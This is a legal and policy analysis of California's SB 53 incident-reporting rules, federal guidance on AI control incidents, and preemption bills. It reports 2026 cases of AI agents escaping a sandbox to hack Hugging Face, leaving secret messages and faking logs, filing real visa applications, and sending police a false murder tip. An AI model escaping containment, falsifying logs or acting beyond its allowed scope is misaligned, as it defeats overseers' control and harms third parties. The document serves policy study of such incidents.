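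4. **Deception of the developer.** An agent that disabled or misled its operator's monitoring would normally be covered, and there is no need to show an increase in catastrophic risk. The agencies would probably exclude a model that someone had deliberately altered to deceive its developer. A model that lied in a conversation but could take no other actions might not count as an agent at all.

The gaps mainly concern humans who misuse or steal models. The agencies left these gaps because they wrote the guidance for cases in which the AI system is the source of the problem. They treat a stolen model as the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which other federal guidance exists. But Cal OES could not fill them by designating the Key Practices together with CIRCIA, because each federal document probably has to meet all the clause's conditions by itself.

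The guidance also focuses on training and evaluation. The definition of a control incident includes events during an agent's "use", but the agencies wrote only that the practices "may" apply to companies that deploy agents. This leaves some doubt about whether the guidance applies to incidents after a model's release, which SB 53 covers as fully as incidents in testing.

### "Notify Government"

Whether the Key Practices contain an adequate reporting standard depends mostly on practice 9, "Notify Government". According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for companies to share information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. Reports to these agencies could satisfy the clause.

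Timing is the more serious issue. Hoefer, Johnson and the NSA's announcement do not mention a deadline. If the practice sets a deadline of 15 days or less from discovery, the Key Practices would match California's ordinary rule. If it recommends only prompt notice, Cal OES would have to decide whether "prompt" is close enough to 15 days, and a developer might argue that a month was prompt for a complicated incident. If it includes no timing at all, the standard probably could not be substantially equivalent on a part-by-part reading. Cal OES would also need to find something comparable to the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

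The guidance does better on investigation. Hoefer noted that it calls on companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did, analyze root causes and prepare after-action reports. California requires only four basic items in a report and no particular investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, argued that existing regimes do not reliably ensure that incidents are independently investigated or that the industry learns from them. The Key Practices address part of this problem, but their investigation provisions would make the reporting standard itself stricter only if companies were also expected to share the results with the government.

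### Is the guidance intended to address catastrophic risk?

The introduction to the Key Practices does not use the term "catastrophic risk". The agencies describe their aim as helping companies prevent, prepare for and respond to "incidents in which SI systems do not act as intended or authorized". ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Such incidents could include an agent making an unauthorized payment of $20.

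Even so, the condition is probably met. One of the three routes to catastrophe in SB 53's definition is a model evading its developer's or user's control, and several of the practices are meant to prevent that. For example, the agencies advise companies to pay particular attention to channels through which agents could copy model weights or run models without monitoring. The clause requires that a document be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but this need not be its only purpose. Measures against minor loss of control can also prevent major loss of control.

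An opponent would object that almost any security guidance could qualify on this reasoning, so the condition would exclude little. The objection has some force, but the Key Practices specifically concern the unsupervised behavior of highly capable AI agents, which is much closer to SB 53's subject than general cybersecurity advice is.

### Why the Key Practices are the hardest case

The other candidates fail because the task force has published no known standard, the testing framework has no known reporting term, and CIRCIA concerns a different kind of incident. The Key Practices are a federal guidance document about dangerous failures of advanced AI, and they include a practice on notifying the government. Whether they qualify depends on how Cal OES interprets "substantially equivalent".

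If each part of a standard has to match, the guidance should fail even if practice 9 set a tight deadline, because it omits stolen weights and catastrophic misuse by humans. If Cal OES compares the standards as a whole, a supporter could argue that early reports of many control failures are worth more than a legal right to hear about disasters, which the state would learn of from the news anyway. That argument is reasonable as policy but less convincing as a reading of the statute, because the Legislature chose to require reports of misuse and theft as well as loss of control, and a developer relying on the guidance might no longer have to explain its part in misuse or theft.

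The wording is also an obstacle, because a company would have to judge which actions were "significant" and which of its own policies were "implicit". The agencies left incident severity scores for future work, and they advise each organization to set its own criteria and severity scoring for control incidents and near-misses. They also note that whether some practices apply may depend on severity. A developer could therefore set high thresholds, report very little and claim that it had followed the guidance. This flexibility is sensible in voluntary advice for a new field, but the Office of Administrative Law might well find it too unclear for a California regulation.

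Developers might not want to use the designation either. The clause obliges a developer that opts in to meet the designated document's standards, and the text does not clearly limit this to reporting standards. On a broad reading, a company that opted in to the Key Practices could violate state law by failing to run drills or by giving an agent more network access than it needed. Cal OES could try to prevent this by designating only the reporting practices, although the clause refers to designating documents and does not mention parts of them.

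Under the ordinary state rules, by contrast, a large developer may go years without having to report an incident. A company that already planned to follow the federal guidance would gain little by making its promise enforceable in California. The designation would appeal most to a company that expected to have a critical safety incident outside the Key Practices' scope, and that is a good reason for Cal OES not to make the designation.

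The Key Practices would probably not qualify in Illinois even if California accepted them, because they advise companies to work with independent external auditors and evaluators but do not require an audit.

A later federal document could come much closer. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The workshop examined attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse and malfunction as well as unintended actions. NIST listed sharing incident information and updating its general cybersecurity incident guidelines among the areas for future work. A document that covered all these kinds of incident, with a 15-day deadline and a shorter one for emergencies, could qualify on either reading of the clause. The current Key Practices are labeled version 1.0, so Cal OES has a practical reason to wait for the next version.

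## Which incidents of 2026 would state and federal rules have caught?

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an Anthropic model filed visa applications on a live State Department website, and an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report either of its incidents. Whether it required OpenAI to report the break-in is a closer question than state officials have suggested. All three would probably count as control incidents under the federal Key Practices, which the agencies published in October, after the incidents.

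| | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 2026 | May and August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Developer's detection | Days after the attack, by OpenAI's account | Hoefer gives no date | Late September |
| Disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | October | To the police in early October, and publicly that month |
| Critical safety incident under SB 53? | Disputed, but the state says no | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
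| Control incident under the Key Practices? | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The SB 53 row assumes that the models involved were above the act's computing threshold. If they were not, the developers had no duty to report anything about them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an environment with no route to the open internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. The state later alleged in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days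 and involved hundreds of agents.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

The Key Practices clearly cover this incident. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only inside the test, so breaking into another company was an uninstructed action. It was plainly significant, and it compromised the isolation that OpenAI had imposed to limit the task. The incident still qualifies even though OpenAI had removed some safeguards itself, because the agents defeated one that was still in place.

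### Did SB 53 require a report?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI soon after OpenAI's disclosure, concludes that the state laws "arguably" did not require OpenAI to report. Nobody has reported an injury or damage on the catastrophic scale, so the only category of reportable incident that could still apply is deception of the developer, which has three elements.

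The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible but uncertain. The agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

That evidence appeared in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deceptive, but it is hard to see why an agent would fake a log except to mislead whoever reads it. The case for this element now looks considerably stronger than it did when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

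The second element requires that the deception happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That wording is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a controlled environment. As Arnold and Llerena pointed out, it was not designed to elicit a cyberattack on a real company. Nothing suggests that it was designed to elicit faked logs, either. OpenAI could argue that a test with the safety filters off is designed to elicit every kind of misbehavior. But if that were enough, the exclusion would cover most serious safety testing, and the Legislature would have had no reason to write "this behavior".

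The last element is the hardest to satisfy. The model must have acted "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argued that an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties or property damage that the statute addresses. They added that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so the Legislature can't have meant greater hacking ability alone.

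One could reasonably reply that the small loss at Hugging Face does not settle the question, because this element concerns the risk that the model's behavior revealed. Hundreds of agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, and they concealed some of it. The statute lists both the evasion and the unsupervised cyberattack as ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. If similar agents attacked a hospital network or a power grid, hidden coordination and false logs would make them harder to stop. The weakness of this argument is that it gets from Hugging Face to mass casualties by assuming a different target and a much worse outcome.

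Based on the evidence now public, the first two elements are probably met, and the third may or may not be. OpenAI's position that it had no duty to report would be defensible but not obviously right.

State officials have been more definite. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly committee on 10 August, before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs, that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This is true, but it doesn't address whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Cal OES's view would still make it harder for the Attorney General to seek a penalty for failing to report, since a company could say it had read the law as the responsible agency did.

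The definition is also somewhat circular. The duty to report depends on whether the model was deceptive and whether the episode reveals a greater risk of catastrophe, but a company may need a full investigation to find out. Arnold and Llerena objected that incident reporting is supposed to produce this information, so the law should not require anyone to have it before filing a report.

Even if SB 53 had applied, the state might have learned little from a report that it didn't learn from the news. If OpenAI discovered the attack on or after 6 July, its public account came out within 15 days of discovery, and a report to Cal OES needs only a few basic facts. OpenAI would not have had to include how well it had secured the test environment, how long detection took or whether there had been similar incidents before. The outside investigation left some of these gaps because the investigators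 had agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

### Wiener's response

Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong, but that he had more work to do because AI keeps changing quickly. By September he was stressing what California had lost when Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," he told Mission Local, citing the bill's multiple "pathways" for state involvement. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that SB 1047 could also have required audits and made companies do more to prevent a loss of control.

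Both statements can be true, since a law can be useful and still miss an important case. Newsom's office replied to such criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November under two older, more general laws, alleging a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

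Neither claim requires the Attorney General to prove that the break-in was a critical safety incident. SB 53 could still become relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. The complaint's introduction does not make that argument, but it does allege that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Those allegations resemble violations of SB 53's separate rules on following a published safety framework and not making false statements, which would apply whether or not the break-in was reportable.

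Some of the lawsuit's language would support an argument that SB 53 required a report, although the lawsuit is not a ruling and does not clearly make that argument itself. The California Department of Justice wrote that nearly any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet could be at risk in a future loss of control. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the episode revealed no material increase in catastrophic risk, but "at risk" is a much looser standard than SB 53's.

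The complaint also suggests how many incidents SB 53's reports may miss. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned this number through an investigation, and it accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

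### The visa applications

In a test by Anthropic, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, according to Hoefer. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

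None of SB 53's four categories fits. There is no sign that anyone stole or altered model weights, suffered an injury or lost $1 billion. The deception category covers only deception of the developer, and if the model misled anyone, it was the State Department. It would also be very hard to show that unfinished visa forms revealed an increased risk of catastrophe, as that category requires. Anthropic would therefore not have needed the exclusion for evaluations, which would not have applied because a test of filling out forms is not designed to elicit deception.

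The federal definition fits much better. Anthropic had told the model to work in a practice environment, and the model broke that limit by using a live government website. Someone could still argue that the model was following instructions, because Anthropic had told it to submit a form. The definition covers implicit policies as well as explicit ones, so it doesn't require Anthropic to have had a written rule against filing real applications. Hoefer also thought the episode looked like a control incident.

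The word "significant" may not apply, since the applications were incomplete and had no known effect. If one of them was too minor to be a control incident, it might still have been a near-miss, because a model that files one real application by mistake may well file more, as this model did.

### The false tip to the police

During a test in July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. The police criticized the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

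SB 53 again required no report, as far as the public facts show. The model deceived the police, not Anthropic, and nobody is known to have been hurt. If officers had acted on the tip and injured someone during an arrest, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. The duty to report would then have depended on what the police did, since the model's behavior would have been the same.

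The tip was probably a control incident under the Key Practices if nobody had told the model to send it. The agencies list contacting outsiders without permission as an example. The tip also seems more significant than the visa applications, because a false accusation of murder could seriously harm an innocent person.

This case shows a weakness in any reporting deadline that starts at discovery. Even if SB 53 had covered the tip, Anthropic could have met the 15-day deadline by reporting it in mid-October, about three months after the event. A company that monitors its models poorly gets more time than one that monitors them well. The federal guidance handles this better, at least on paper, because it also covers monitoring.

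### Broad guidance and a narrow law

In these three cases, the voluntary federal guidance would have covered more than SB 53, which is binding but applied to at most one of the incidents.

It is hard to say how much the voluntary approach would lose. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications before the guidance came out, which suggests that some companies will report without being forced to. But if the state's complaint is accurate, OpenAI withheld details of its incidents even from an Attorney General with a subpoena, and a company that does that seems unlikely to volunteer everything to NIST.

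The federal-equivalence clause could in theory give the wide federal definition the force of state law. If the Key Practices had existed before July, Cal OES had designated them, and OpenAI had opted in, failing to report the break-in to the federal agencies might have violated California law. But a company that knew its agents were escaping from tests would have had an obvious reason not to opt in.

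These cases also favor the federal guidance more than a different selection might. In all three, an AI system acted without instructions, the kind of event the agencies wrote the guidance for. None involved stolen model weights or a person using a model to build a weapon, two areas where SB 53 covers events that the Key Practices omit. The three incidents also come from only two companies and are public because somebody noticed and disclosed them, so they don't show how often such events happen, or whether other developers have had fewer incidents or have just disclosed less. KQED noted in July that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had had no containment failures, and Meta has since disclosed some.

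### Near-misses and candid reports

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* addressed both narrow reporting rules and companies' reluctance to report. It recommended extending the rules to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports, because existing regimes do not reliably lead to investigation or learning. Hoefer endorsed the idea, explaining that near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, and not just what failed once in an accident. A collection of near-misses could also show which safeguards work and which alarming behaviors rarely lead to harm.

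The Hugging Face case somewhat supports this argument. If OpenAI had reported the irregular activity it saw in May, other people could have asked about its test environment weeks before the attack. A report might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI had the information and kept testing. But an outside agency would have had less reason to keep the tests on schedule.

Getting companies to report candidly is harder than widening the definition of an incident. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer pointed out that plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors would want the same information. California's lawsuit shows that this concern is realistic, since the complaint's introduction cites OpenAI's admission of 80 losses of control and Bonta repeated the figure at his press conference. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not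 to count their own losses of control. Arnold and Llerena described a related problem with voluntary disclosure, where companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They suggested letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that the government gets the information without punishing the companies that looked hardest for problems.

The lawsuit can also support the opposite conclusion. The state accuses OpenAI of careless testing, misleading the public and obstructing an investigation, and reporting rules that protected a company from all such claims would remove much of the pressure to be careful. A narrower protection that only barred using a prompt, honest report as evidence against the company that filed it would keep most of that pressure. SB 53 offers less protection than this, because it keeps incident reports from the public but doesn't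 stop the Attorney General from using them in court. A company might therefore be more candid with NIST than with Cal OES.

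## What happens to the clause if California tightens its law or Congress overrides it?

If California adopted a stricter reporting duty, a federal standard would find it harder to qualify under the clause, and Cal OES might have to revoke a designation it had already made. The clause would have no effect if a federal law overrode California's reporting duty. Both changes are plausible. Newsom's administration recommended wider incident reporting in November 2026, his successor has promised to act from January, and the main frontier AI bill in Congress would preempt state rules on the subject.

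### California's plans

On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. One of the four topics he set was the definition of a critical safety incident. The agency had to advise on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" broad enough to cover recent ones at large frontier developers. Newsom probably had the Hugging Face break-in in mind, since the order's preamble mentions AI agents that defeated security protocols and hacked other companies. The order did not change the definition, because only the Legislature can do that.

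The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's announcement lists expanded incident reporting among the proposals, along with state-set baseline standards and verified protocols for containing and shutting down models. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the incident-reporting section looked "great on a quick first read" but that a lot depends on the details of the legislative text.

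Neither the order nor the list of proposals in the announcement addresses federal equivalence. Newsom wrote in the order that federal action was "not forthcoming", which may explain the omission. A year earlier, he had presented the clause as a way to align California with federal standards once they existed.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and others, similarly recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats how to sort incoming reports as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. The summary presents SB 53 as an experiment that could inform federal policy, but makes no recommendation about designating federal standards. One of the writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES, so the report's ideas may well reach the officials who would handle a designation.

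Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting", independent verification and shutdown powers. His administration will also decide whether to use the clause, because Cal OES is part of the Governor's office. His statement that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" suggests he has little enthusiasm for designating guidance like the Key Practices, which let each company set its own severity thresholds.

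### How a stricter state duty would raise the bar

Subdivision (h), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, compares a federal document with the reporting standards "required by this section", and doesn't limit the comparison to the section as it stood in 2025. Cal OES must revoke a designation if the conditions are "no longer met", which can happen if the federal standard becomes weaker or California's becomes stricter.

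A wider definition of a critical safety incident would widen the reporting duty, because the reporting section requires developers to report "any critical safety incident". A developer might object that SB 53 defines the term in a different section, so a new definition would not change what "this section" requires, but that objection is weak.

A new duty would matter more if the Legislature put it in its own section. For example, the Legislature could leave section 22757.13 unchanged and write a separate section requiring developers to report near-misses. This would not affect any designation, because the standard would stay the same and a federal document could qualify without covering near-misses. But deemed compliance would not extend to the new section, so developers would still have to report near-misses to the state.

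The Legislature could instead widen the definition. In the earlier example of Calder, an invented developer, Cal OES designated a federal guidance document with effect from 1 October 2027. The document had a ten-day deadline but otherwise matched California's rules. Suppose the Legislature then drops the injury condition for loss of control, so that from 1 January 2028 developers must report every loss of control of a frontier model.

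On 20 January 2028 Calder discovers that one of its agents has escaped from a test and broken into a university's computers. Nobody was injured. Calder would not have had to report this to anyone under the old definition. Under the new one, the ordinary state rules require a report by 4 February, while the federal guidance still requires nothing.

The guidance would no longer be substantially equivalent if Cal OES compared the two standards part by part, because it omits a large class of incidents. It would probably also fail a comparison of the standards as a whole, since receiving reports of rare disasters five days sooner would do little to make up for receiving no reports of most escapes. Cal OES would therefore have to revoke the designation.

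Revocation would take months. If Cal OES published a notice on 7 January and the Office of Administrative Law filed the repeal in April, the repeal would normally take effect on 1 July. Until then, Calder could argue that it owed California no report because it had met the federal guidance in full, relying on a literal reading of "to the extent that". The wider definition would bind developers that had never opted in, but might not bind Calder.

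The Legislature could prevent this by ending existing designations in the same bill, since a statute can override a regulation without a new rulemaking. It could also provide that a designation never covers incidents the state adds later. There appears to be no designation yet, and Cal OES has a good reason to wait until it knows what the Legislature will do in 2027. Otherwise, it might have to start repealing the regulation soon after adopting it.

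A wider definition would also weaken the case for the Key Practices. A supporter can currently argue that the Practices cover control incidents broadly enough to make up for what they omit. If California also required reports of harmless losses of control, the Practices' coverage would not be much broader than the state's, and it would offset the omissions less easily.

Another change under discussion would make a company a large frontier developer if it spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, endorsed the idea. More companies would then face civil penalties for failing to report, but the comparison with federal standards would stay the same.

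### Deference and preemption

Under the clause, California chooses to defer to a federal standard. Congress can also override, or preempt, state law without the state's consent, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. Congress can do this expressly, by stating which state laws it overrides. Courts can also find implied preemption, for example where a company cannot obey both laws or where the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

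| | Deference under the clause | Express preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Cal OES | Congress |
| Must the federal standard match California's? | Yes, substantially | No |
| Which developers it affects | Those that declare their intent | All that the federal law covers |
| If the federal standard later weakens | Cal OES must revoke the designation | California stays bound unless Congress provides otherwise |
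| Can California enforce the federal standard? | Partly, since a breach violates state law | Only as far as federal law allows |

Congress could also pass a reporting law that sets a minimum and lets states require more. In November, Newsom urged Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The clause would be most useful under a federal minimum, because developers would have both federal and state duties, and Cal OES could let one report satisfy both if the federal rules were strict enough.

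If Congress instead set a maximum, states could not require more than federal law does. Developers would have to follow the federal rules anyway, so declaring to Cal OES that they intend to would be pointless.

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". In March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch federal law that would preempt existing and future state AI legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules for frontier AI, describes both measures.

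Neither the executive order nor the recommendations override SB 53. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute, and the recommendations have no legal force unless Congress acts on them. The task force would have to persuade a court that an existing law or constitutional rule overrides SB 53. CSIS mentions no suit against the act in its account of the task force, but its analysis only covers events through June 2026.

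A preemption suit would have little basis today. No federal law clearly requires developers to report escapes by AI agents, and the Key Practices are voluntary, so it is hard to identify a federal duty that conflicts with California's. The task force could argue instead that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce or compels companies to speak. The clause would help little against those arguments, because it doesn't remove any state duty until Cal OES designates a federal equivalent.

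The threat to funding is different because it could pressure California without a court ruling. State officials could point to the clause as evidence that SB 53 is not onerous and leaves room for a national standard. That is a political argument, though, and federal officials could dismiss it by noting that the state has not designated any federal standard.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill in Congress is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. A draft they circulated in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

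The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill's text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, defines a critical safety incident using the same four categories as SB 53. The main difference is that loss of control or tampering with model weights would count even if no one is killed or injured.

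The federal definition would therefore cover a theft of model weights even if it hurt nobody. It would also cover the break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control, if the models involved were frontier models under the bill. OpenAI's lawyers would not have to argue, as they might under SB 53, about whether the agents had deceived the company or revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

The penalties would also be tougher. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for many violations, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders to restrict a dangerous model. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

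If Congress passed these reporting rules without overriding the states, Cal OES would have a much better candidate for designation than the Key Practices. Their triggers are at least as broad as California's, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses nearly the same thresholds for deaths and property damage. The bill would still need a deadline close to 15 days and an emergency rule comparable to California's 24-hour one.

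But the bill would override state duties too. According to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, it would preempt state laws on incident reporting, audits and risk disclosure if they place "new substantive obligations" on developers. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers SB 53, since it could mean obligations that states adopt after the federal act or any obligations beyond the federal ones. The second meaning fits the sponsors' aims better. Their summary of the bill, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, describes uniform national standards for incident reporting that avoid a patchwork of state rules. The standards would not be uniform if the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois stayed in force.

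If the second meaning is right, the federal law most likely to satisfy the clause would also remove the state duty that the clause modifies. If the first meaning is right, SB 53's current duty would survive, but California might not be able to expand it. Becerra would then have a strong incentive to get a bill enacted before Congress acted.

BillTrack50's summary also describes an exception for consumer protection and the protection of minors. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, so part of it might fit within the exception. The state might also try to enforce the federal reporting duty through the Unfair Competition Law. Developers would reply that this brought back state enforcement through a different law, and the outcome would depend on how Congress worded the exception.

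The FRONTIER Act has made slow progress and is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted the committee to amend and vote on it in September. After the Hugging Face incident, he also wanted the committee to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

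### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has pitched its own draft bill to members of Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the draft's system of independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report the risk to the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

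This duty requires the evaluator to warn the government of a danger, whereas SB 53 requires the developer to report an incident that has happened. If a federal law contained only the evaluator's duty, Cal OES could not reasonably designate it, because a developer that discovered a deadly loss of control between assessments would not have to report it. The 72 hours would also start when the assessment ended, not when anyone first noticed the problem.

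The draft would also preempt some state AI laws. If those included incident reporting laws and Congress added no reporting duty for developers, the government would receive fewer reports than it is entitled to now. The wording may change, since Anthropic has said it will revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

Critics see a larger danger in passing a weak federal law first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation later. An Anthropic spokesperson described the proposals as sensible policies that the company had promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June. Hashim's concern is most serious if the federal law preempts state laws, because states could not make up for its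 weaknesses while Congress debated a replacement.

### Could the clause protect SB 53 from preemption?

The clause could help defend SB 53 against an argument that state and federal duties conflict, because California has already offered to accept federal reporting in place of its own. Suppose a federal law required developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and prohibited them from sending the same information to anyone else. A developer that also reported to Cal OES would break that law. If Cal OES designated the federal law, the developer could declare its intent to follow the federal law instead, report only to Commerce, and comply with both laws.

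The clause could also help California rebut a claim that its reporting duty obstructs federal policy. A company might argue that Congress wanted a single reporting channel so that engineers could concentrate on containing an incident. California could answer that the clause already allows a single channel and doesn't require companies to send the state a copy.

Both uses depend on Cal OES designating a federal law. Without a designation, a developer has no federal route to choose, and a court would see only that Cal OES "may" create one. California could try to strengthen its case by designating a law quickly, but ordinary rulemaking takes months, and a court might rule on a request to suspend the state duty before it is finished.

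The clause also does not help where a conflict is most likely. Cal OES could accept federal laws about as strict as California's, but a conflict over deadlines would more often involve a weaker federal law. Suppose Congress gave developers 30 days to investigate and report, and required secrecy in the meantime. Filing California's 15-day report would violate the secrecy rule, but Cal OES probably could not designate the federal law as substantially equivalent, because its deadline would be twice as long.

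A designation might even let challengers make a new argument, that federal officials deliberately kept the Key Practices voluntary, perhaps to encourage candid reports, and that California undermined that choice by attaching legal consequences to them. California would have a good answer, because the consequences apply only to developers that opt in, and those developers can opt out again. Voluntary guidance by itself also probably cannot preempt a state statute.

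The clause offers almost no protection against an express override. If Congress prohibited states from enforcing incident-reporting duties on AI developers, a court would ask whether section 22757.13 imposed such a duty, which it plainly does. California's willingness to accept federal reports would not change that answer, and the clause would lose its effect along with the duty it modifies.

Congress could exempt state laws that treat compliance with federal rules as compliance with their own. California could then argue that the clause qualified, although Congress might expect a state to accept every federal report rather than leave the choice to an agency. An override could also be temporary, like the three-year one in the June draft. Preemption normally doesn't repeal a state law, so California could probably enforce SB 53 again, including the clause, when the override expired.

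### Would SB 53 make a good national standard?

Congress could also adopt California's rules as the national standard and then preempt the states. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, argued against this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, which it wrote soon after Newsom signed the act. ARI called SB 53 a good first step on transparency but found four things missing:

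- **Verification.** Nobody systematically checks whether companies follow their safety frameworks, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.
- **Standards.** A company may promise very little in its framework, and it can drop a promise by publishing a new version.
- **Updates.** Congress may take years to amend a law, so a federal agency would need the power to change which developers, models and incidents the law covers.
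- **Emergency response.** A company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

ARI also quoted Newsom's own assessment that the law "does a little, not enough."

The point about updates matters most for incident reporting, and events since then support it. SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when agents broke into Hugging Face and the state concluded that its law did not require a report. California started work on a new definition in September. Attitudes to shutdown powers changed just as fast. CSIS found in its analysis through June that support for requiring them had fallen and that newer state bills left them out, but by September Newsom was asking for advice on a mandatory "kill switch". If Congress had copied SB 53 in 2025 and preempted the states, California could not have responded this way, and the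 narrow definition would have remained until Congress changed it.

ARI's argument does not criticize the clause, which uses SB 53 as a minimum for federal standards and lets that minimum rise. The argument is also weaker against the FRONTIER Act than against a copy of SB 53, because the bill provides for licensed evaluators and emergency orders and gives the new Under Secretary some power to make rules. But the sponsors call that power "narrow" in their section-by-section summary, and a future Under Secretary might not be able to add new kinds of incident as problems emerged.

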